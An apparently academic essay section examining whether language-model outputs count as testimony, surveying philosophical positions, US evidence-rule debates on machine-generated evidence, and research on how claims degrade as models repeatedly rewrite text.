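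The argument resembles a well-known puzzle about a driver who looks at the only real barn in a countryside full of fake ones. Many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is a barn. A reader who finds one reliable page by chance among many unreliable ones may be in the same position. However, the comparison holds only if the other pages are unreliable, and the fact that a model wrote them doesn't show that they are.

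Whether it is reasonable to trust web pages by default depends partly on how accurate model-written pages are, as some invented figures show. Suppose models wrote 35% of all pages, and 95% of human-written pages are right about some kind of fact. If 90% of the model-written pages are also right, a page picked at random has a 93% chance of being right, which gives readers little reason to stop trusting web pages. If only half of them are right, the chance falls to 79%, and a careful reader would want to check anything important. Dolezal and colleagues found no link between AI text and factual errors, which is weak evidence that the first case is closer to the truth.

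Some anti-reductionists can use this reply more easily than others. Under Presumptive Right, only a reason to think a report false or unlikely to be true counts as a defeater, so model authorship alone is not one. Burge's entitlement depends on the text being a sign of a rational source, so doubt about the source weakens it whatever the error rate. A reader who then cites error rates to restore their trust is giving the kind of positive reason that reductionists require.

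The general argument therefore seems too strong if it is meant to show that readers should not believe web pages at all. The spread of model-generated text is a reason for care, and it becomes a defeater for trusting a claim when the reader also has reason to think that models do badly on claims of that kind.

### A checked proof and an unsourced time

Default trust can still be reasonable after a chain of models if the chain ends in something its users understand. Suppose one model writes a proof and a second rewrites it in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check each step. The Lean proof is too long for anyone to read, but a mathematician runs the checker and it finds no errors. Duede and Davey argue that the mathematician may now believe the theorem, because the checker does what a human checker would do, only faster. The mathematician could say at any moment what the checker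 is doing, such as testing whether inference 15,435 follows by a standard rule.

The entitlement comes from the checker, not from either model, and would lapse if someone found a fault in the checker. The mathematician must still make sure that the formal statement has its intended meaning. If the models had only announced a proof without producing one, the checker would have had nothing to check.

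Default trust can fail in the flood example. Suppose the student first reads the second model's answer on an unsigned web page and takes it for the work of a local historian. By Burge's standard they are entitled to believe it, because they have no reason to think that conditions are abnormal. They then learn that a model wrote the page without looking anything up, and that it gives exact times for little-known events just as readily when its training text contained none. The page might therefore have given the same time even if nobody had ever reported one, and this possibility is a defeater that default trust alone can't overcome. The wall did fail a little after four, and every link may have copied the woman's report correctly, but the student now needs the newspaper article or similar evidence to remain entitled to believe the reported time.

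## The case that a model's output is not testimony

Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about when a hearer may believe a speaker, but both assume there is a speaker. Several philosophers deny that there is one when the words come from a language model. If they are right, nobody has told the student when the flood wall failed, and the belief that it failed "around 4 a.m." needs a different kind of support. They appeal to intention, assurance, cooperation and concern for truth, and any one of these arguments could fail while the others hold.

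The simplest argument is that testimony needs a speaker who means to inform someone. When the woman by the river spoke to the reporter, she chose to say what she believed and could have said something else. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine has no such choice. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) explains that Williams allowed machines states that resemble beliefs in aiming at truth and responding to evidence. But people can say the opposite of what they believe without anything being wrong with them, while a machine whose output departs from its inner state has broken down. Williams thought that because a machine can't be insincere, it asserts things only metaphorically.

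Williams's argument suits a machine built to print truths. A language model can write a true answer, a short story or a lie on request, and none of these has to be a malfunction. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, allows that models may be capable of insincerity, and thinks that arguing they have no intentions at all misses the main issue. Passengers can learn a gate number from an airport loudspeaker whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement. If they learn it in the same way, refusing to call the computer's announcement testimony is only a choice of words. Anyone who thinks the distinction is more than verbal has to explain what a speaker's intention adds to the hearer's reasons.

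### Giving one's word

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman offer such an explanation. On their assurance view, telling people something invites them to trust the speaker, who answers for its truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Hinchman's conditions for telling. In plain words, the woman tells the reporter that the wall fell at four if the reporter recognises that, in asserting it, she intends:

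- to give the reporter a reason to believe it;
- the reporter to recognise that intention;
- the reporter to gain the reason directly from recognising it.

The last condition distinguishes telling someone something from leaving evidence of it. A fingerprint shows that someone was in a shop whether or not they meant to leave it, but a person can only give an assurance intentionally.

A model without intentions can't meet these conditions, and it is hard to see how it could be accountable for anything. Schlangen (2025), a computational linguist, holds that only a person can assert, because asserting means presenting oneself as having good reasons for a belief. On this view, chatbots produce only "loose talk". Álvarez and Espinosa emphasise social penalties: people who lie or are careless lose their reputations, which gives hearers some reason to expect honesty. A doctor who misses a common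 disease deserves blame, but a driver has no reason to feel betrayed by a speedometer that fails.

In the flood example, the woman gave her word to the reporter, and the newspaper gave its word to its readers. The owner of the tourism site may have done the same by publishing the page. The second model gave no assurance, so the student has nobody's word that the time is correct.

The standard objection is Jennifer Lackey's eavesdropper case. Suppose a neighbour overhears the woman through an open window. She has assured only the reporter, because she doesn't know the neighbour is there. But if the neighbour knows just as much about her and is just as good at judging reports, the assurance seems to make the reporter's belief no better justified than the neighbour's. The student might then be able to learn from the model without an assurance, as the neighbour does from the woman.

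The comparison is imperfect, because the speaker the neighbour overhears is giving her word to somebody and has a reason to be careful. The example shows that a hearer doesn't have to be the person assured, but it doesn't show that a report would be just as good if the speaker had assured no one.

Hinchman's conditions also seem too demanding for young children. They require understanding what other people intend you to think about their intentions, which most children can't do until they are about five or six. Younger children still learn from their parents. If a three-year-old can gain knowledge from an exchange that doesn't meet the conditions, then failing to meet them isn't enough to make the student's exchange with the model worthless.

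### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari looks instead at what conversations are for. The starting point is Paul Grice's idea that people who talk to each other are cooperating, and so try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The argument has six steps:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for the hearer.
2. Present-day language models can't have discursive respect.
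3. So they can't speak cooperatively.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That takes the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

Discursive respect is a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly. When the reporter asks what time the wall fell, the woman has discursive respect if she tries to get the answer right for the reporter's sake.

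Almotahari supports the second step by considering what people owe to chatbots. In a joint activity, someone who accepts another's respect without returning it is free riding. A person who walks away while a friend is in the middle of a sentence therefore owes the friend an explanation. Someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it nothing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no respect for the user in the first place, or the user would have to return it. The same test is meant to rule out a mechanical substitute for respect, since anything that played the same part in conversation would create the same duty. (Some users do feel that they should be polite. Almotahari compares them to gamers who dislike hurting a virtual dog but know it isn't real.)

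Almotahari suggests that chatbots lack the capacity to be harmed by disrespect, for example by being made to feel small. But this capacity seems separate from getting things right for the hearer. A system that could not suffer from rudeness might still work out exactly what a student wants to know and answer accurately, and the student could learn a great deal from it.

Almotahari accepts that people could learn from such a system, but compares it to a macaque giving a reliable signal. The system would pass on knowledge without asserting anything in the argument's technical sense. Small children's reports also fall outside that sense, because adults manage the conversation for them. Most people would still call a child's report testimony, so the conclusion is narrower than it first appears.

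### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024) that a model's false answers should be called bullshit rather than hallucinations. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter asserts things without caring whether they are true, and hides this indifference. According to Wyatt's *Output first*, Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A speaker who is indifferent to the truth produces soft bullshit if they don't mean to mislead anyone about their own aims, and hard bullshit if they do. Hicks and colleagues argue that language models produce at least the soft kind.

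Indifference to the truth matters because a speaker who would have said "4 a.m." whatever had happened gives a hearer no reason to believe it. In 2025 Gunkel and Coghlan replied that many models are not indifferent in this way, because a model's output appears to track the truth when developers tune it for correct answers. They also think the comparison with people is misleading, because a human bullshitter could care about the truth, whereas it is doubtful that a model could care about anything.

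Their remaining objection is that the charge applies to good and bad answers alike. In Wyatt's examples, ChatGPT lists five recent articles that turn out not to exist, and Claude finds real flaws in a draft paper. Hicks and colleagues would have to call both outputs bullshit. Gunkel and Coghlan would reserve the word for outputs with faults such as falsity, bad logic or shallowness, however they came about. Wyatt proposes a simpler test, under which an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

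These definitions are fairer to good answers but don't help a reader decide what to believe. Someone has to look for the five articles before calling the list bullshit, but the student needs to know beforehand whether the model's answers depend on the facts about events like this flood. Gunkel and Coghlan's point about training is more useful, although such training may do little for obscure events.

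The charge of bullshit is also hard to reconcile with the argument that models can't assert anything, because on Frankfurt's definition a bullshitter makes assertions. Almotahari thinks the label may even be too generous, since a bullshitter at least understands how truth ought to govern what people assert. Almotahari explains this with Michael Dummett's comparison to chess. To understand winning, a person must know which positions count as wins and also that players try to reach them. Likewise, to understand truth, a person must know that speakers aim at it when they make assertions. Almotahari doubts that models know this, and therefore doubts that they know what English sentences mean.

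### Instruments, proxies and make-believe

If a model's output isn't testimony, people may still learn from it as they learn from a clock. The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished between learning something because a person tells us and learning it by observing them. Almotahari suggests that models may belong with the things people observe. Ernest Sosa and Sanford Goldberg have both compared beliefs based on testimony with beliefs based on instruments. An instrument must reliably give true information in the conditions where someone uses it. Goldberg adds that it makes no sense to criticise an instrument for reasoning badly, as one might criticise a witness.

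On this account, the student needs what a local reductionist would ask for, a record of the model's accuracy on events like the flood. In a chain, each instrument needs calibrating. If someone sets the kitchen clock by a hall clock that is ten minutes slow, the kitchen clock will show the wrong time even if it runs perfectly. Similarly, even if the second model reproduces the tourism page exactly, the student also needs to know how well the first model reproduced the newspaper. Alternatively, the student can check the final answer against something outside the chain, such as the river gauge.

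The developer may instead be the speaker. In "Artificial Speech and Its Authors" (2013), Philip Nickel proposed treating machine speech as proxy speech, for which law or convention makes a separate party responsible. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in 2024, when it held Air Canada liable for wrong information that its website chatbot had given a passenger about fares. On this view, the reader of a model's answer would be relying on the company's word, and could believe the answer to the extent that the company is trustworthy and takes responsibility for what the model writes.

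An airline can reasonably answer for statements about its own fares. It is less plausible that an AI company is telling the student when the flood wall failed, because nobody at the company has considered the question and companies routinely warn users that their models make mistakes. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) also finds the proxy account unsatisfactory, and proposes a separate category of "proto-assertion" for chatbots.

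A chain of proxies needs a responsible party at every step. The newspaper could take responsibility for the article, the first company for its model's draft, the site owner for the page, and the second company for the final answer. If the second company declines, the student can't turn to the others, because the answer doesn't identify them. If it accepts, the student can complain to it, but it may have no better evidence about the flood than the student does. Accepting responsibility would support the student's belief only if being liable made the company check such claims, or stop its model from answering when it couldn't check them.

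Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes that people who talk to a chatbot are playing a game of make-believe. They pretend that it is an agent with beliefs who makes assertions, but they needn't believe this. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) explains the idea with a distinction from the philosopher Kendall Walton. Children who use living-room furniture in a game care about the story, whereas someone who uses the constellation Orion to give directions talks as if there were a hunter in the sky but cares about where the stars are. Mallory thinks chatbot users are more like the person giving directions, because the pretence helps them learn about something real.

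Pretending that a chatbot is an expert can't make its answer more likely to be true. The justification for believing it has to come from how the system works and how well its outputs match the facts. Mallory therefore links the account to the study of scientific instruments, so the pretence mainly explains why people find chatbots easy to read as instruments. *Chatting with Bots* objects that, on this account, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop for conversation, which overlooks what advanced models can do.

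Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also treats outputs as fictions, but describes them as invented examples of a class of appropriate text. The model's makers construct this class, and the model represents it. A plausible page about the flood would then be an example of what such pages look like. Whether that gives a reader any reason to believe the page depends on how strictly the makers limited appropriate pages to true ones.

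Ruyant adds that these fictions can have real effects when people adopt them, and the tourism page is a good example. The first model produced a fictional page of town history, and the owner published it as real. This added a human speaker to the chain, one who might never have checked the time. The second model then learned from the page as it would from any other text. A chain of fictions can carry knowledge only if someone checks the claim when it is first presented as fact.

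### Machine output in American courts

American courts have had to decide whether a machine's output counts as someone's statement. The hearsay rule generally bars a party from using a statement made outside the courtroom to prove that the statement is true. The reporter's testimony that the woman had said the wall fell at four would normally be hearsay, because the other side couldn't question her. But Federal Rule of Evidence 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, so purely machine-generated output generally falls outside the hearsay rule.

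In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates border agents had recorded for an arrest. The marker wasn't hearsay because the program had placed and labelled it automatically, though a label typed by a person would have been. A language model's answer is harder to classify. Someone's words are still subject to the hearsay rule when a computer only stores or relays them, and the answer "around 4 a.m." may just be the woman's statement, relayed several times. Without a record of where the time came from, a judge would struggle to tell whether the model had relayed it or generated it.

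Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives a different reason for thinking that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee Judge Furman chairs, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, worries that AI output could reach a jury without anyone testing its reliability. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party presents AI output without an expert.

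The committee responded with a proposed Rule 707, which it released for public comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied the standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. The text quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* exempted "basic scientific instruments". Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some saw no need for a rule yet.

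On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to study a revised draft instead of moving the proposal forward. The revision covers only artificial intelligence and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have tested it. These are mostly questions about an instrument. The note also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

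The revised draft would need a new round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI.

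## The case that a model's output is testimony, or close enough

Philosophers who deny that models testify mostly start from what the speaker lacks. Those more willing to call a model's output testimony tend to start from the hearer, who reads a sentence, understands it and often ends up with a true belief. Some of them think a machine can testify, while others think it does something similar. The differences are easiest to see when something goes wrong.

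Suppose a hospital leaflet gives the dose of an arthritis drug as 10 milligrams once a week. A health website has a model write a page that gives the dose as 10 milligrams once a day. A chatbot's developer includes that page in the chatbot's training text. A man caring for his mother asks the chatbot how much she should take, reads "10 milligrams once a day" and believes it. It isn't obvious who told him this, if anyone did, or who should answer for the mistake.

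### Learning from what speakers state

In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey argues that hearers learn from what speakers say rather than from what speakers believe. She opposes the view that a speaker passes on a belief, along with whatever justification or knowledge comes with it.

One of Lackey's examples is Bertha, whose brain lesion makes her misidentify animals in a consistent way. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse. A surgeon then alters the lesion so that whenever she means to report a horse, she reports a deer. The two faults cancel out, so Bertha reports deer correctly every time, although she never believes she has seen one. Lackey concludes that a neighbour can learn from Bertha that there was a deer on the path.

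For this kind of learning, Lackey requires that the speaker's statement be reliable and that the hearer have positive reasons to accept it. Good reasons are not enough without reliability. In another example, Fred rightly trusts Helen, who tells him that Pauline is reliable about birds. Pauline is in fact hopeless about birds. Fred is reasonable to believe what Pauline tells him about the albatross, but he doesn't gain knowledge from it. The son would be in Fred's position if a nurse he trusts had told him that the chatbot was reliable about medicines.

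If Lackey is right about Bertha, it may not matter whether the chatbot believes anything. But Bertha is reliable because she looks at the animal each time, so she would have reported a horse if one had been on the path. A chatbot answering from its weights doesn't check the leaflet. If the hospital changed the dose tomorrow, the chatbot would keep giving the old one until its developer retrained it or let it look the dose up. Its answer is therefore reliable only if the training text was accurate and up to date and training preserved the detail. A model is more likely to meet Lackey's condition for a common drug than for one covered by a single, carelessly written page in its training text.

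Faulkner (2009), in a review of *Learning from Words*, agrees that people could learn from Bertha, but only as they learn from a thermometer, by checking how well its readings match the facts. Faulkner thinks knowledge is distinctively testimonial only when someone else's knowledge explains it, and Bertha knows nothing about the animals she reports. On this reading, Lackey's theory is a sophisticated form of reductionism. This is a serious objection to how Lackey classifies the case, but it doesn't change the practical advice, because both philosophers would tell the son to find out how reliable the chatbot is about drugs like this one.

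Lackey excludes machines from the theory and limits testimony to persons, including some animals, because persons have intentions, desires and goals. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, report an objection from Billy Wheeler: if speakers needn't believe what they testify, why can't an instrument testify too? Lackey's own definition makes the restriction look even odder. It counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends to convey some information, or if people reasonably take the act to convey it. Freiman (2024) notes in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that a generous reader could apply the second half to a chatbot. Lackey could reply that a chatbot performs no acts, but would then have to defend the restriction to persons separately.

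Christopher Green makes the boldest claim, that "machine testimony really is testimony". Green argues that two beliefs have the same kind of basis if they have the same content and epistemic status, come from the same ability in the hearer, and feel the same to the hearer. The son would have read a pharmacist's message the same way he read the chatbot's, so by this test the chatbot probably testified to him. The requirement of equal epistemic status is the weak point, because the two beliefs are equally well supported only if a pharmacist's responsibility for the answer adds no support, which Green's opponents deny. The test also can't be used to decide who is responsible for the wrong dose, because it covers only the hearer.

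### Whether anyone can sanction a model

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that something can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those it deals with can hold it accountable through sanctions. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs merely have to be probable. A model then tuned to give correct answers may meet it. Butlin and Viebahn think current models fail the second requirement, but they don't rule out machine assertion in principle.

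As *Chatting with Bots* explains, Butlin and Viebahn think a sanction has three elements: other people keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how often chatbots are right, and developers use human ratings to change what models produce. But losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting bad readings. It responds to complaints, but it would be strange to say that anyone had punished it.

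The son could give the chatbot's answer a bad rating. The developer could retrain the model, block it from answering questions about doses, or withdraw it. Some of these measures would cost the company money, but none would be bad for the model unless it had interests. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests would probably require the model to be conscious or to care about something. Similarly, Schlangen thinks commitments don't exist unless breaking them can have consequences.

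For accuracy, though, the harm may not matter. The thermometer gives better readings after recalibration even though it cares about nothing. Later users need complaints to reach whatever produced the mistake, and in a chain of models they often won't. If the chatbot's developer hears from the son and corrects the dose, the website's page will still have the daily dose, and the next model trained on it may repeat the error.

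By Butlin and Viebahn's standard, neither model asserted the dose to the son. The website's owner may have asserted it by publishing the page, and the chatbot's developer did so only if it adopted the chatbot's words as its own. If neither did, nobody told the son anything false, and his complaint is about a faulty product.

### Proto-assertion

*Chatting with Bots*, by Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, takes these objections seriously but finds a flat denial unsatisfying. Developers tune chatbots to be informative, and chatbots switch between stating, asking, recommending and making things up. Researchers who complain that a model presents falsehoods as facts assume that it presents some things as facts. When someone challenges an answer, a chatbot can often defend it, explain it or take it back, which clocks and recorded messages cannot do.

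Williams and Bayne reject Mallory's make-believe account because it makes chatbots too much like calculators. They also give two reasons against the proxy account. First, someone who speaks through a proxy is usually easy to identify, like a father who sends his daughter to the shop for flour, but there is no such person when a general-purpose chatbot answers a question. Second, even if there is someone to speak for, the proxy must be either a mere mouthpiece or an interpreter. A police department, for example, might endorse in advance every traffic fine that an AI system issues. Chatbots seem to be more than mouthpieces, and interpreting what the department thinks would require the very abilities that are in doubt.

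Williams and Bayne's own proposal is that chatbots produce what they call proto-assertion, as toddlers do. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is doing more than making a noise, but she isn't yet a full participant in the practice of assertion. She may say "dino!" at a picture with only a confused idea of what a dinosaur is, and she only partly grasps what other people know and the rules for making claims. Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses.

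Part of Williams and Bayne's evidence comes from inside the models. In 2024, Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity in two models from Meta's LLaMA family that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne take this to suggest something at least partly like belief, though other researchers urge caution about such findings. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object to the idea that assertion comes in degrees, because they think one either asserts something or doesn't, as with betting or promising.

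The gradual picture is a plausible description of how children learn to speak, and it fits chatbots better than either extreme. It is less helpful about trust. An adult who hears "zoo!" fills in the rest from what they know about the child's day, whereas the son asked about the dose because he didn't know it. If he challenged the chatbot, it might fluently defend the daily dose. It would probably withdraw the claim if he showed it the leaflet, but by then he wouldn't need the correction. On Williams and Bayne's account, the chatbot proto-asserted the dose, but the account doesn't determine who is responsible for that claim. Parents are usually responsible for what a toddler says, and it is unclear who has that role for a chatbot.

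### Quasi-testimony and the charge of human bias

Freiman and Miller's category, quasi-testimony, is older and has weaker requirements. A machine's linguistic output is quasi-testimony in a given setting if its makers designed it to seem like testimony to people, and if it conforms to a standard like the one that would govern a human speaker there. An automated gate announcement at an airport qualifies, as does the date printed on a photograph, which works like a person's statement of when it was taken. An ECG trace doesn't qualify, because it isn't linguistic. Passengers can have what Freiman and Miller call quasi-trust in the announcement, meaning that they feel entitled to expect it to be right and don't merely predict that it will be.

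It is unclear how the standard applies to a wrong answer. If every output must meet it, the chatbot's wrong dose isn't quasi-testimony, which is odd, since false testimony from a person is still testimony. If the makers only need to have built the system to meet it, the chatbot quasi-testified to the son, and its makers are the obvious people to answer for the error. The second reading fits better with Freiman and Miller's emphasis on the people who design, calibrate and maintain instruments.

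Freiman and Miller kept the prefix "quasi" because they saw four differences between people and machines. They thought machines couldn't joke, couldn't leave their scripts, lacked moral worth, and made mistakes no person would make, such as charging a driver $81 billion for a tank of petrol. Current chatbots joke and go off script easily, and Freiman and Miller wrote that such machines would force a rethink. Williams and Bayne add that a category broad enough to include loudspeakers misses what is distinctive about chatbots.

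Freiman has since done some of that rethinking. Freiman (2023) argued in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* that beliefs people get from chatbots count as neither testimony-based nor instrument-based, because the usual theory of testimony assumes a human source and the usual theory of instruments deals with signs and readings, not sentences. In 2024, Freiman traced the assumption of a human source to three demands on a testifier, each of which excludes machines regardless of what they produce: that it intends to tell people things, that others can judge it as a rational and responsible agent, and that people can trust it and not merely rely on it.

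The charge of human bias is fair to a degree. Testimony doesn't seem to require intention, because readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries even though Plath may never have meant anyone to read them. Responsibility is harder to dismiss. When a dose is wrong, somebody has to correct the record and perhaps compensate the patient, and anyone who drops the responsibility requirement still has to explain who that is. Freiman assigns responsibility to the many people and institutions behind the system but leaves the exact division for later work.

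Freiman's replacement concept is AI-testimony. A person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if four things hold:

- the output states a proposition, or lets the person infer one;
- an AI generated it and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved;
- the person experiences it much as they would experience a human's testimony;
- the proposition is true.

This list is too broad because it omits reliability. If the chatbot had guessed "once a week" and happened to be right, the son would count as knowing the dose. Adding Lackey's reliability condition would fix this. The definition is also narrow in that it requires a human recipient, so it covers the chatbot's answer to the son but not the step from the web page to the chatbot. The page may also fall outside the definition if the site's owner chose it from several drafts. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He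 Plays*, makes this objection with the example of a student who generates several essays, picks one and hands it in. Her professor may learn something from the essay, but a human selected it.

Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI can testify but argues that "quasi-testimony" is an unnecessary category, and uses an argument from deception to defend "technological testimony" instead. Wheeler and Philip Nickel had already held that a machine can assert something only if it is capable of insincerity. A call-centre recording is insincere in this sense if it tells callers they are third in line when the designers chose the number to stop them hanging up. Freiman and Miller thought this requirement too strict, since it would exclude an honest gate announcement. Dropping "quasi" lets us say simply that the chatbot testified to the son. It also makes it more pressing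 to ask who answers for the dose, and Weng Hong accepts that AI testimony needs a framework of norms.

### What depends on the label

Bell doubts that new categories are very useful. Someone choosing between two chatbots needs to know their track records, their likely biases and whether other sources agree with them, and no definition of AI-testimony provides any of that. Bell suggests treating a model as if it were a human testifier, then asking whether the known differences between models and people would change the answer to the question at hand. This seems right for most practical purposes, provided people look for those differences.

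Cummins (2026), in *Can Machines Testify?*, sees more at stake, because if a model's outputs can't be testimony, the usual ways of justifying belief in testimony don't apply to them. This matters little to a reductionist, who thinks the son needs evidence of the chatbot's reliability whatever its output is called. It matters more to an anti-reductionist, because the default right to believe covers only what somebody, or something, has told us. If the chatbot only displayed a reading, the son needed a reason to rely on it from the start.

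Responsibility also depends partly on whether the output is labelled testimony. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, hold that a machine's assertions can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that the company can always take that responsibility. A speaker owes the truth to the person they address, but Löhr argues that a company selling a chatbot that keeps learning is answerable for a defective product, not for every mistaken statement. Löhr would rather broaden the idea of responsibility to include the chatbot than conclude that it doesn't speak. But a chatbot that accepted the blame could do little more than apologise, and the Air Canada ruling shows that a tribunal can hold a company responsible for a specific statement.

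A chain also raises the question of what each link is responsible for. Freiman and Miller discuss an objection they credit to Sanford Goldberg, that the makers of a thermometer vouch for it in general but not for a particular reading of 38.2°C. They reply that human testifiers sometimes don't vouch for the content of a message either. For example, a constable on patrol wants to know how his wife is and asks a paperboy. The paperboy asks a woman hanging out laundry, she asks a neighbour, and the neighbour asks the wife. The answer, "She's fine," comes back through the same people. Everyone except the wife is responsible only for passing the message on correctly.

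If models are relays of this kind, the chatbot was not at fault, since it repeated the page accurately. The error arose when the website's model turned a week into a day, and the owner who published the page is best placed to answer for it. But while the constable can ask the paperboy who gave him the message, the chatbot's answer contains no trace of the website, so the son would probably complain to the wrong company.

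Other questions have the same answer whether we call the chatbot's answers testimony, proto-assertions or instrument readings. If it gives the right dose for 95 drugs in 100, that figure is the same under each label. And if the son asks another chatbot that learned from the same page, and it also answers "once a day", he has no more reason to believe the dose than before.

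## Does a claim lose support at each step?

The time of the flood reached the student through a newspaper, a model, a web page and a second model. John Locke would have said the student had weaker grounds for believing it than the newspaper's readers did. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), Locke argued that people should believe a claim only as strongly as its grounds allow, and that testimony weakens as it gets further from the original fact. An eyewitness gives good evidence, an equally honest person who only heard the eyewitness gives weaker evidence, and someone who repeats that second person gives weaker evidence still. Locke pointed to the English courts, which accepted a certified copy of a record but not a copy of the copy. He also complained that some people think an opinion gains force as it gets older.

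Hume thought it absurd that people in the distant future should doubt that Julius Caesar existed, yet if every step weakened the evidence, they should, and the evidence for ancient history should already have disappeared. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he replied that the links between a past event and a modern book are countless but all alike, and "depend on the fidelity of Printers and Copyists". Anyone who trusts one edition to reproduce the last has the same reason to trust the others, so the length of the chain doesn't weaken the reader's belief.

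This explains why readers keep believing. Whether they are right to do so depends on how much error each copy adds.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Take a yes-or-no claim, such as that the flood wall failed before sunrise. Suppose each link passes on what it received with probability r and otherwise reverses it. After the next link, the claim is right if it was right before and the link kept it, or if it was wrong before and the link reversed it. Each link therefore multiplies the claim's advantage over a coin toss by 2r − 1. If the first report was true, the chance that the claim is still right after n links is:

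1/2 + 1/2 (2r − 1)ⁿ

If each link repeats a claim correctly with probability r = 0.95, a yes-or-no claim has about a 0.80 chance of being correct after five links and 0.67 after ten. In a very long chain, the chance approaches 0.5. Claims with many possible answers do worse, because a second mistake rarely corrects the first. For a clock time, the chance after n links is close to rⁿ, which is about 0.77 after five links and 0.60 after ten.

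Careful printers have a much higher r. If each edition reverses a given claim only once in 10,000 times, the claim still has a 99% chance of being right after a hundred editions. So support does fall, as Locke said, but it can fall too slowly for anyone to notice, as Hume said.

Information theory has a more general result, the data-processing inequality. If each link draws only on the one before it, no link can carry more information about the original event than its predecessor. In symbols, if X is the event, Y the newspaper's report and Z a page written only from that report, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I(X; Y) is the amount of information Y carries about X. The inequality doesn't require any loss, since an exact copy carries as much information as its original. It also doesn't apply when a later link draws on another source, such as the river gauge.

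### Printers copy, but models rewrite

Hume's reply suits printers because they set the same letters in the same order. A slip usually produces a misspelling that readers can spot, and they can check the text against surviving copies of an earlier edition. A model that rewrites a page generates every word anew, and its mistakes read as smoothly as the rest. *ForTIFAI* (2025) explains that a model normally can't go back and change a word it has generated, so it continues from the error and may produce a coherent but false story.

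In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English documents into another language and back a hundred times, and had another model compare each version with the original. One news item reported that a court had fined a lorry driver after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. The second version was nearly right. By the tenth, a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and by the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after an explosion. The figure was still there after a hundred rounds, but its currency and meaning had changed.

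Facts disappeared about five times as fast when text was translated through Thai as when it was translated through French. Stricter instructions and less random word choice slowed the drift. The models were small, with seven to nine billion weights, and few web pages will be translated close to a hundred times, so the experiment is better evidence of how meaning drifts than of how fast it drifts in practice.

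The instruction matters in ordinary retelling too. In an earlier study, a message survived well as 15 model agents retold it in turn. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) points out that the researchers had told the agents to pass it on "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the meaning decayed significantly faster. People who ask a model to write a page that will attract tourists may not include such an instruction.

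Rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five models paraphrased or simplified sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on a scan, but the paraphrase attributed the feature to the disease. Averaged over the tasks, the models changed the expressed certainty in 30% to 49% of cases, and most models were more likely to raise it than lower it.

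Belem and colleagues then had each model paraphrase its own output five times. With scientific sentences, most of the change in certainty came in the first round. With medical sentences it kept growing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. If each round had raised the certainty of another 20% of the remaining sentences, the total would have been 67%, so later rounds had less effect than the first. Larger models were not consistently better. Asking the models to keep the original certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases, but the certainty of about 40% of the scientific paraphrases still changed. These measurements are somewhat noisy because a model judged the certainty, and even people agreed only weakly about it.

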